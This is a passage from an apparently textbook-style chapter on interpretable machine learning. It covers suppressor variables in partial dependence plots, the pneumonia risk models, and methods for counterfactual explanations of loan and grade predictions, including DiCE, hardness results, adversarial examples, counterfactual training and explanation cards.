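In the pneumonia data, asthma was at least associated with survival. A partial dependence curve can also be steep for a *suppressor variable*, which has no association with the outcome but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. For example, a laboratory machine's readings may drift from day to day. The reading from a patient's blood sample contains a sign of illness plus the drift, while the reading from an empty tube contains only the drift. The empty-tube reading doesn't predict illness by itself, but subtracting it from the blood reading makes the diagnosis more accurate.

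Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed this situation with two features. Let the outcome $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\eta$ be noise that averages zero and is independent of $z$. The features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ predicts the outcome perfectly, because $z + \eta - \eta = z$. To find its partial dependence on $x_2$, we fix $x_2$ and average over $x_1$:

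$$PD(x_2) = E[x_1] - x_2 = 0 - x_2 = -x_2$$

The curve falls by 1 for every unit of $x_2$, and a plot of accumulated local effects has the same slope. The marginal plot for $x_2$, by contrast, is flat:

$$E[f \mid x_2] = E[z \mid x_2] = 0$$

The result still holds when $x_2$ measures the noise imperfectly. Suppose the noise in $x_1$ has standard deviation $s_1$, the noise in $x_2$ has standard deviation $s_2$, and their correlation is $c$. The best linear estimate of the noise in $x_1$ is then $c(s_1/s_2)x_2$, so the best linear model subtracts this amount:

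$$f = x_1 - c\frac{s_1}{s_2}x_2$$

The partial dependence on $x_2$ has a slope of $-c s_1/s_2$, which is zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated. In one example from Wilming and colleagues, the correlation $c$ is 0.8 and the variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are 0.8 and 0.5, so the slope is −0.8 × √1.6 ≈ −1.01. This is slightly steeper than the slope of 1 for the feature that carries all the information about the outcome.

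Counterfactual explanations behave the same way. The simple model predicts 1 for an input with $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. The nearest point on the decision boundary, by straight-line distance, is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, so half the required change is to the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is associated with the outcome, and by that definition partial dependence gives the wrong answer. The curve correctly describes the model, which uses $x_2$ and would predict badly without it. But it would be wrong to conclude that $x_2$ affects the outcome. The back-door conditions rule out this reading because $x_1$ is a consequence of $x_2$ in Wilming and colleagues' causal diagram, which breaks the second condition. Anyone who includes every available feature in the hope of blocking all back-door paths can run into this problem.

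### What the doctors could see

The asthma plot was a poor guide to the effects of asthma, but it let people who understood hospital care spot a dangerous pattern before anyone used the model on patients. The team in the 1990s did not have that advantage with their most accurate models, neural networks. They chose logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per feature, even though on one dataset it ranked a patient who died above a survivor only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the networks.

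The researchers reasoned that the networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining. But they worried that the networks might also have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about, for example that pregnancy lowers risk, which could appear in the data because pregnant women receive prompt treatment. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

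The newer model's plots showed that the worry was reasonable, because they also associate chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana says he believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

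Partial dependence plots of the neural networks could have revealed such patterns, but Friedman had not yet proposed the method. These plots also show averages, so they might have hidden a pattern confined to one group of patients. The plots of the additive model's 56 terms, by contrast, describe the whole model.

Some of the plots reflected how the hospitals had recorded their data. The curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which would be medically surprising. Caruana and colleagues checked and found no patient with a recorded heart rate in that range. The database listed a heart rate of zero for 91 per cent of patients, apparently because staff entered normal heart rates as zero.

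Once doctors recognise a bad pattern, they can edit the model. Deleting the asthma term leaves the average score unchanged, because the term averages zero. Removing the asthma column and retraining is riskier, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from correlated features such as wheezing. Doctors can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented hospital, the correct difference for patients who go without intensive care is +0.78 in log odds instead of −0.65. That number has to come from medical knowledge, because measuring it would mean withholding intensive care from patients with asthma. Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical.

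## Law school grades and diabetes risk: finding a counterfactual explanation

A pneumonia patient with a high predicted risk of death may want to know which values in her own record would have given a lower prediction. A partial dependence curve averaged over 14,199 people gives her little help with this. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for such questions. Writing about European data protection law, they argued that people can understand an automated decision, contest it or plan for the next one without learning how the model works inside. In their definition, only the features named in the explanation change, and the change is ideally as small as possible.

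### Five students and three patients

In their first example, Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to predict a student's average grade in the first year of law school. Its inputs were the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. The predictions were scaled so that 0 was an average grade. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a prediction of exactly 0.

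| Student | GPA | LSAT | Race | Prediction | Counterfactual with prediction 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 39.0 | White | 0.17 | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 48.0 | White | 0.54 | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black | −0.77 | LSAT 33.5 and white |
| 4 | 2.4 | 28.5 | Black | −0.83 | LSAT 35.8 and white |
| 5 | 2.7 | 18.3 | White | −0.57 | LSAT 34.9 |

The first two students had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe a worse exam result. The counterfactuals for both black students change their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race.

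Race may have affected the white students' predictions even though their counterfactuals do not change it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features that a prediction depends on. In an earlier run, where race could take any numerical value, the search changed it from 0 to 0.3 for the first student and from 0 to 0.9 for the second.

The second example is a similar network that uses eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, to predict the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage on a scale from 0 to 1. For a target risk of 0.5, the first two patients' counterfactuals changed only the two-hour serum insulin level, to 154.3 and 169.5 respectively. The third patient's changed two features, with a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three counterfactuals had a predicted risk of 0.51, slightly above the target.

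The printed statements leave out the patients' original values, so a reader cannot tell how large the changes are or whether insulin went up or down. They also treat glucose and insulin as if one could change without the other. Wachter and colleagues accepted this because accurate causal models are hard to build, and because counterfactuals can help people spot mistakes in their records, where a typing error in the insulin column would not affect the glucose column.

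### Searching for a counterfactual

Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ a candidate counterfactual and $y'$ the target output. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the candidate and the original. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Training a network is a similar calculation with the roles reversed, because training adjusts the weights for fixed data, while this search adjusts the data for fixed weights. The same software can therefore do both:

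1. Choose a target output and decide how close to it is close enough.
2. Start from a random candidate $x'$ and a small $\lambda$.
3. Work out which small change to each feature would reduce the total, change the features accordingly, and repeat until the total stops falling.
4. If the model's output is still too far from the target, increase $\lambda$ and return to step 3.
5. Run the whole search again from other random starting points and keep the best result.

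The last step is necessary because a search can get stuck at a candidate that is better than its immediate neighbours but worse than one further away. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

As an invented example, suppose a bank calculates a score from income and savings, both in thousands:

$$\text{score} = 0.02 \cdot \text{income} + 0.05 \cdot \text{savings}$$

The model approves applicants with a score of at least 1.5. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 4 has a score of 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is 0.3 too low. Raising income by 15 (0.02 × 15 = 0.3) or savings by 6 (0.05 × 6 = 0.3) would close the gap.

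To see why $\lambda$ has to grow, suppose the search can change only income and the distance is the change in income divided by 15. With $\lambda = 5$, any change adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target score, so the search leaves the application as it is. With $\lambda = 10$, it raises income by 6.7 and reaches a score of 1.33. With $\lambda = 100$, it raises income by 14.2 and reaches 1.483, and with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ it reaches 1.498. The search always stops slightly short of the threshold, and the bank would refuse an applicant with a score of 1.498. We should therefore aim a little above the threshold and run the model on the result to check its *validity*, meaning that it changes the decision.

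### How the distance affects the answer

Features have different units, so we need some way to compare a change in income with a change in savings. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD) and adding up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD is the median distance from the median. For incomes of 30, 40, 50, 65 and 200, the median is 50 and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 15 and 150. The median of those distances is 15, so the MAD is 15. If the richest person earned 2,000 instead, the MAD would still be 15, but the standard deviation would be more than ten times as large.

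Suppose the MADs are 15 for income and 4 for savings. Raising income by 15 is then a distance of 15/15 = 1, and raising savings by 6 is a distance of 6/4 = 1.5, so the nearest counterfactual is the higher income. If the bank instead calculates the MADs from customers whose savings vary more, the MAD for savings might be 8. The distance for savings is then 6/8 = 0.75, and the bank would tell the same applicant about savings. The model and the applicant haven't changed, so the explanation partly reflects the chosen distance measure.

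The way we combine the scaled changes matters as well as the scale. With MADs of 15 for income and 4 for savings, splitting the change evenly (income +7.5 and savings +3) gives a distance of 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, which is larger than the distance for changing income alone. If we square each scaled change before adding, the nearest counterfactual raises income by about 10.4 and savings by about 1.8. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones, so it tends to spread the change over many features.

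Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on the law students. The table shows the results for three of them.

| Distance | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0, white | GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0, black | GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3, white |
| Squared changes | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9, white | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6, white |
| Squared changes, each divided by the standard deviation | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1, white | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1, white |
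| Absolute changes, each divided by the MAD | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4, white | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9, white |

Without scaling, the distance counts one point of GPA the same as one point on the exam, although GPAs vary over a much smaller range. The search therefore makes large changes to GPA and produces impossible values such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD distance, GPA stays at its original value for all five students.

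The search gave race meaningless values such as 0.9 and −0.3, so it was run once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and the nearer result was kept. The MAD is also a poor scale for features like race. If more than half of the rows share a value, as with the pneumonia patients whose recorded heart rate was zero, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

### Sparse, plausible, actionable and diverse

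A short distance is not enough to make a counterfactual useful, and later work added four further requirements:

- *Sparsity* means changing few features.
- *Plausibility* means that the new input resembles real data, preferably real cases with the desired outcome.
- *Actionability* means respecting limits on what can change, for example that nobody gets younger.
- *Diversity* applies to a set of counterfactuals and means that they differ from one another, so that a person who can't use one might use another.

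These requirements can conflict. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method called DiCE that combines several of them in one total. To find $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together, DiCE minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}(f(c_i), y') + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

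The determinant, $\det(K)$, measures diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

In the loan example, DiCE could return the income change twice, or one income change and one savings change. DiCE averages distances over features instead of adding them, so with MADs of 15 and 4 the income change is 0.5 from the original and the savings change is 0.75. The two changes are 1.25 from each other. Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$, the weight on distance from the original, to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$, the weight on diversity, to 1. Leaving out the loss, two copies of the income change give a total of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.25, and the mixed pair gives 0.5 × 0.625 − 0.80 = −0.49. DiCE minimises this total, so it chooses the mixed pair even though its members are further from the original on average.

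DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with one that falls to zero once the model's predicted probability reaches about 0.73, safely past the 0.5 at which the decision changes. With a target of 1, a squared penalty would keep pushing the candidate away from the original long after the decision had changed.

Sparsity is hard to include in a smooth loss function, so DiCE handles it after generating the counterfactuals. It takes numerical features that changed only slightly and restores them to their original values, one at a time, as long as the counterfactual still changes the model's decision. Users can supply actionability limits, such as a maximum income or a list of features that must not change.

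Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about incomes, loans and bail, with 500 randomly chosen inputs from each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it generated ten at once. Simpler methods without the diversity term often returned duplicates or failed. On bail decisions, most of the ten counterfactuals from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs because they were more diverse.

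One of the inputs was a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicted an income of at most 50,000 dollars. DiCE found four profiles with a higher prediction:

- a married man of 65 with a master's degree
- a self-employed woman of 34 with a doctorate
- a married woman of 47 who works 33 hours a week in a white-collar job
- a married woman of 22 who has been to professional school and works 57 hours a week

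All four are valid and diverse, but it would be absurd to offer the first to the woman as advice. Marriage probably appears because married people in the data have higher incomes. Mothilal and colleagues suggest filtering the results with known causal rules, for example that people can't gain a degree while getting younger.

They also tested how much a few counterfactuals reveal about the decision boundary near an input. They built a rule that gives any new input the same decision as the nearest example, either the original input or one of at most ten counterfactuals. Near the original, the rule predicted the model's decisions about as accurately as LIME, a method that fits a linear model to 5,000 sampled points. The rule was meant to approximate how a person would guess from the same examples, but no people took part, and real readers may guess less consistently.

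DiCE users have to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ before seeing the options. Multi-objective search postpones that choice. Dandl and colleagues proposed such a method in 2020, and *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on an R package, describes it in detail. The method scores each candidate separately on validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility, and discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto set*.

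Here are four changes that would get the loan approved, again with MADs of 15 and 4. The last column is invented.

| Change | Distance | Features changed | Distance to the nearest real applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +15 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Savings +6 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Income +7.5, savings +3 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Income +20 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.9 |

The search discards the last change because the first is nearer, more plausible and just as sparse. It keeps the other three because each is better than its rivals in some respect. The method finds candidates with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly takes a population of candidates, randomly alters and combines them, and keeps the best.

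*Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) points out that users can read the trade-offs directly from the Pareto set, which also supplies diverse counterfactuals. But somebody still has to choose which counterfactuals to show the applicant, and a bank could choose the one that best suits its own interests.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual is often infeasible

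Checking validity takes one run of the model, but checking *minimality*, meaning that no smaller change would do, requires ruling out every nearer input. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, reviewed what computer scientists have proved about this problem. Finding the nearest counterfactual is *NP-hard* for ensembles of models and for most single models. If an algorithm could do it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, that algorithm could also be used to solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most experts believe that none exists.

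The exceptions include decision trees and models whose output only moves in one direction as a feature increases. A single tree is easy because we can find the smallest change that reaches each leaf with the desired outcome, then take the smallest of these. With many trees, we would have to consider combinations of leaves. Ten trees with six leaves each have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations, although many are contradictory.

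Artelt and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, even finding a counterfactual guaranteed to be within a fixed multiple of the smallest distance is hard. Adding a plausibility requirement does not seem to make the problem easier. These are worst-case results, mostly for yes-or-no features, so the search may be quick for a particular model. Finding a valid counterfactual is usually easy, since any past applicant whom the model approved will do. But the common search methods do not guarantee the nearest one, so a bank that uses them shouldn't tell an applicant that no smaller change would have been enough.

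Better algorithms cannot remove another kind of limit. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, wrote down nine logical properties that one might want from a method and proved that seven combinations of them are impossible. One of these combinations is:

- *Success*: the method gives at least one explanation for every input.
- *Novelty*: an explanation contains only values that the input doesn't already have.
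- *Strong validity*: every input that contains the explanation's values gets a different decision from the original.

The conflict appears in a model with two yes-or-no features that approves an application when exactly one of them is "yes". The model refuses an applicant with two noes. Novelty means that the explanation for this applicant can contain only "yes" values. Changing the first feature to "yes" gets the applicant approved, but an applicant with two yeses also has that value and is refused. The same is true of the second feature, and changing both leads to a refusal, so no explanation has all three properties. Most methods give up strong validity and require only that the change works for that particular applicant.

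The same model rules out another combination of requirements. Suppose we want everyone with the same decision to receive the same explanation, as we might when explaining the model as a whole. An applicant with two noes and an applicant with two yeses are both refused, but any value in a shared explanation would already belong to one of them. Only an empty explanation, which is useless, would satisfy novelty for both.

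Amgoud and Cooper show that the compatible combinations of the nine properties lead to five types of counterfactual. Some identify values that the input must lose for the decision to change, and others identify new values that would change it. Nearly all existing methods produce just one of the five types. None of the nine properties corresponds to sparsity, plausibility or diversity, so the theorems do not show that these three are incompatible. The evidence for trade-offs among them comes from experiments such as the tests of DiCE.

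### The same search produces adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can make a network label a turtle as a rifle. Searches for adversarial examples and counterfactuals can use the same objective, and Wachter and colleagues called one version of an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can differ otherwise.

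Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts are nevertheless different. His main argument uses a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. If we start from an image of a 3 and find the nearest image that the classifier labels as a 9, that image is a counterfactual. But the classifier is never wrong, so the image does show a 9 and the classifier has not been fooled. A perfect model therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

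On one account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A smaller difference is that an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input for the attacker's purpose, whereas a counterfactual should be as close as possible, because otherwise it may include irrelevant changes. Suppose a loan counterfactual raises the applicant's income and also changes her gender, although the income change alone would have been enough. She may wrongly conclude that she was refused partly because of her gender. Since most searches don't guarantee the nearest counterfactual, it helps to restore each changed feature to its original value, one at a time, and check whether the decision still changes.

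In his dissertation, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2023) describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals that change the model's prediction but not the thing it is trying to predict. He gives the example of an attack in which a loan applicant gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has, which doesn't make her any more likely to repay.

Freiesleben's distinction is clear for digits, because people can see what an image shows, but it is harder to apply to loans. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's income from 50 to 65, nobody knows whether that hypothetical applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben acknowledges that some inputs have no true label. For those inputs, his definition gives no way to tell whether the model has made a mistake.

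He also explains why the nearest counterfactual for an image is often a misclassified image. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, and the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Images of different digits are usually far apart, but the model assigns one of ten labels to everything in between. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to lie where there is no training data and the model's predictions are unreliable. Extrapolation into such regions also distorts partial dependence plots.

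Small changes can also add up. Suppose a score is a sum of all 784 pixels, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction can raise the score by 7.84, although no single pixel looks different. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of linear behaviour, but Freiesleben reviews several competing explanations and considers the question unsettled.

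Models tend to extrapolate better on tables with a few meaningful features, where a distance that favours sparse changes is also less likely to break the relationships between features. An imperceptible change to an image explains almost nothing to a person, even if it is valid and minimal. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) uses multi-objective search to show a range of image changes, from faint to more visible, and scores each image on how realistic it is and how much it alters the model's output.

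### Training a model to have plausible counterfactuals

If the nearest counterfactual is implausible, one response is to search only among plausible inputs. This gives the user a better-looking explanation but leaves the model as it was, and the same model may still change its decision in response to a meaningless edit. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, therefore change the model instead. Their method searches for counterfactuals during training and uses them to adjust the weights:

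1. Pick some training examples and choose a different class as the target for each.
2. Search for counterfactuals by the usual gradual adjustment.
3. Compare the finished counterfactuals with real examples of the target class, and penalise the model for the difference.
4. Treat unfinished counterfactuals from earlier in the search as adversarial examples, and penalise the model for misclassifying them.
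5. Add these penalties to the ordinary prediction error, update the weights and repeat.

The method can also protect features that people cannot change. In one example, an ordinary linear model is about equally sensitive to age and debt. After counterfactual training with age protected, the decision boundary tilts so that debt matters more and age less. An applicant who can change only her debt then needs a smaller change to cross the boundary.

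In experiments, the method reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90 per cent. With protected features, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual shrank by 19 per cent on average. The models also became harder to fool with adversarial examples, as expected from the fourth step.

The method needs a model that can learn by gradual adjustment, such as a neural network. It protects features one at a time, even though features like age and education are related. It also can't explain a decision a bank has already made, because the retrained model might have decided differently.

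## A refused loan: what one counterfactual does and does not tell the applicant

A counterfactual explanation describes an application that the model would approve today. The applicant needs time to act on it, and other things in her life will change in the meantime. She has *recourse*, meaning a way to obtain a different decision, only if the model approves the application she eventually submits. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that lenders attach an *explanation card* to each counterfactual to tell the applicant which conclusions she can safely draw.

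Their example is a decision tree trained on South German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with amounts in Deutsche Mark (DM), Germany's currency before the euro. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual advises her to open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM. The card adds three pieces of information:

- The advice holds as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
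- Changes in other features, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may alter the decision.
- The model also refuses similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM, and the same advice applies to them.

Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account might undo the benefit of saving.

### What the applicant takes for granted

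In a separate invented case, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of 50,000 dollars and an account balance of 4,000. The counterfactual raises the balance to 14,000. She plans to increase her income to 55,000, save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The counterfactual changes only her balance, but her plan also changes her income and age.

Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions people may make about such advice. In the definitions below, $x_0$ is the original application, $x_C$ is the counterfactual, and the model approves every input with $f(x) \ge t$.

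*Monotonicity* means that going further than the advice also works. Take a set $\mathbb{X}$ of approved inputs that includes $x_C$. It is monotonically increasing in feature $j$ if

$$f(x + \lambda e_j) \ge t \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathbb{X} \text{ and every } \lambda \ge 0$$

where $e_j$ is an increase of one unit in feature $j$ alone.

*Stability of the counterfactual* means that the advice survives changes in other features. It requires a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for each feature, with $l < x_C < u$, such that

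$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } l < x < u$$

The limits form a box around the counterfactual, and some of them may be infinite.

*Stability around the input* means that the same advice works for similar people. It requires a box around the original application, with $l < x_0 < u$, such that

$$f(x) < t \le f(x + (x_C - x_0)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } l < x < u$$

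In other words, the model refuses everyone in the box now and would approve all of them after the same change.

The linear loan score from the previous section, 0.02 · income + 0.05 · savings with a threshold of 1.5, satisfies all three if the advice leaves some margin. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 4 (in thousands) needs 6 more in savings to reach the threshold, but any loss of income would then undo the approval. If she saves 8 more, her score is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. The model then approves her at any income above 47.5 combined with savings above 11, because an income of 47.5 and savings of 11 give a score of 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5. More income or savings never lowers the score. Saving 8 more would also be enough for any other refused applicant with a score of at least 1.1.

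A more complicated model can break all three assumptions at once. Here are the decisions of an invented model that uses only age and savings:

| Age | No savings | Savings of 100 | Savings of 200 | Savings of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 25 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 26 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

A 25-year-old with no savings is refused a loan and advised to save 100. This is a valid counterfactual because the model would approve her if she had saved 100 and nothing else had changed. If she saves 200, however, the model rejects her, so approval is not monotonic in savings. The model also rejects her if she saves 100 but turns 26 before reapplying, and it rejects a 24-year-old friend who saves 100.

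Real models can have boundaries like this. Günther and colleagues trained two models on American income data and plotted their decision boundaries. The boundary of a single tree of depth 10 fitted the three assumptions. In a random forest of 20 trees, working longer hours than the counterfactual suggested brought back the unfavourable prediction, and the counterfactual was not usefully stable in other directions either. Both counterfactuals were correct, but a person who received one could not have told which kind of model it came from.

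Unequal advice for similar applicants also raises a question of fairness. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) describe two applicants with comparable finances whom a model refuses. One learns that she should earn 10,000 more, and the other that he should find a co-signer and improve his credit score. Ezzeddine and colleagues regard the difference as a sign of bias. It could also come from an irregular decision boundary or a search that stopped at different places, so an auditor would have to check whether advice differs systematically by a protected characteristic such as gender.

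### How the card is made

A decision tree makes the boxes easy to find, because every path through it is a list of conditions such as "savings of at least 100 DM". Günther and colleagues build the card as follows:

1. Find a counterfactual with DiCE, the method from the previous section, using a genetic search.
2. Follow the counterfactual down the tree and collect the conditions on its path. Together they form a box in which the model always approves.
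3. Do the same for the original application, which gives a box in which the model always refuses.
4. Shift the approval box back by the recommended change, and keep the part that overlaps with the refusal box. Everyone in the overlap receives a refusal now and an approval after the same change.
5. Fill the limits of the boxes into prepared sentences.

A second card, for income prediction, shows the effect of the fourth step. Its advice for a person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice holds for 32 hours or more. Subtracting the recommended increase of 7 hours from that limit gives 25, and the card lists the same advice for people aged 33 to 52 with a bachelor's degree who work 25 to 31 hours.

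A box may exclude cases that would also receive a favourable prediction. On the income card, the advice holds only as long as the person's education does not exceed a master's degree. A doctorate would put her outside the box, where a favourable prediction is no longer guaranteed, though the next leaf of the tree may also give one.

The savings card has a weakness too. It mentions age only for other applicants, although the applicant will get older while she saves. Günther and colleagues limited the boxes to features that a person might change, but a 26-year-old would want to know whether the limit of 26.5 also applies to her.

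If a model's score changes continuously, any counterfactual that scores strictly above the threshold has a box around it containing inputs that would also be approved. The size of the box matters more than its existence, because it may be so small that a pay rise of one dollar would put the applicant outside it. An applicant who sees the limits of the box can judge whether she is likely to stay within them.

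Reading a box off a path works for a single decision tree, but the outcome of a random forest depends on combinations of leaves from many trees, and a neural network has no leaves. Some methods return whole regions of counterfactuals for forests, but a lender with a complicated model may need much more computation to make a card, or may find that the region it can guarantee is tiny.

### What one counterfactual reveals about the model

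The case for cards rests partly on a mathematical result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Suppose an applicant knows that the bank's model $f$ belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with at most eight leaves. Once she hears the decision, she can discard every function in the class that gives a different output for her application. The remaining functions form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. If she also receives an explanation, she can discard every function for which the explanation would be wrong, which leaves the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

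Discarding a few functions out of infinitely many may teach her almost nothing, so the definition compares how flexible the two sets are. It uses *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. We draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and look for the function that matches the labels best:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = E\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

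An explanation is *informative* if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$, which means that the functions still in play have become less able to fit arbitrary labels.

The result for counterfactuals depends on the class of functions and on whether the counterfactual is provably the nearest one:

| What the applicant knows about the model | Any valid counterfactual | Provably nearest counterfactual |
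|---|---|---|
| A tree of unlimited depth | Not informative | Informative |
| Any continuous or differentiable function | Not informative | Informative |
| A tree with a known maximum depth | Informative, for large enough $n$ | |
| A function with a known limit on how fast its score changes | Informative, if she also learns the counterfactual's score | |

A tree of unlimited depth can fit any $n$ random labels, and it can still do so when it must also classify one more input, the counterfactual, as approved. The complexity therefore stays the same. The same argument works for continuous functions, which can also pass through any finite number of points.

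A tree of depth 2, by contrast, has at most four leaves. The applicant's refusal uses one, which leaves three for fitting random labels. The counterfactual uses another and leaves two. The tree can no longer fit some sets of three labelled inputs that it could fit before she received the counterfactual, so the complexity falls.

A limit on how fast the score changes can guarantee approval for inputs near the counterfactual. For example, if the score can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance and is 0.3 above the threshold at the counterfactual, the model must approve every input within 3 units of the counterfactual. If the counterfactual is provably the nearest one, the model must also refuse every input that is closer to the original application than the counterfactual is. But the common search methods don't guarantee finding the nearest one, as the previous section explained.

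In their work on cards, Günther and colleagues add that a counterfactual is informative if the applicant is also told the box, even if she knows only that the model is continuous. Knowing that the model is monotone is not enough alone. If the model approves savings of 100 or more with every other feature held fixed, those approved inputs lie on a single line. Random inputs almost never fall on that line, so the functions under consideration can fit the labels of random inputs as well as before.

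In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues consider the objection that an applicant only wants to know about her own case, not to reconstruct the bank's model. They reply that a method's quality is hard to judge if every explanation stands alone, and that many uninformative explanations are still uninformative when taken together.

The objection still has some force. If the applicant can reproduce the counterfactual exactly and the bank keeps its model, she will get the loan, however irregular the decision boundary is. The theorem applies as soon as she relies on any other input, which is the usual situation because hardly anyone's job, age and bank balance all stay the same for two years. But the definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, so an "informative" explanation may still reveal very little in practice.

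### Equally accurate models, different advice

So far the bank has kept the same model. Banks retrain their models regularly, and even on the same data there are usually many models that predict about equally well. The *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, is the set of models whose training loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the best one:

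$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\theta : L(\theta) \le L(\hat{\theta}) + \epsilon\}$$

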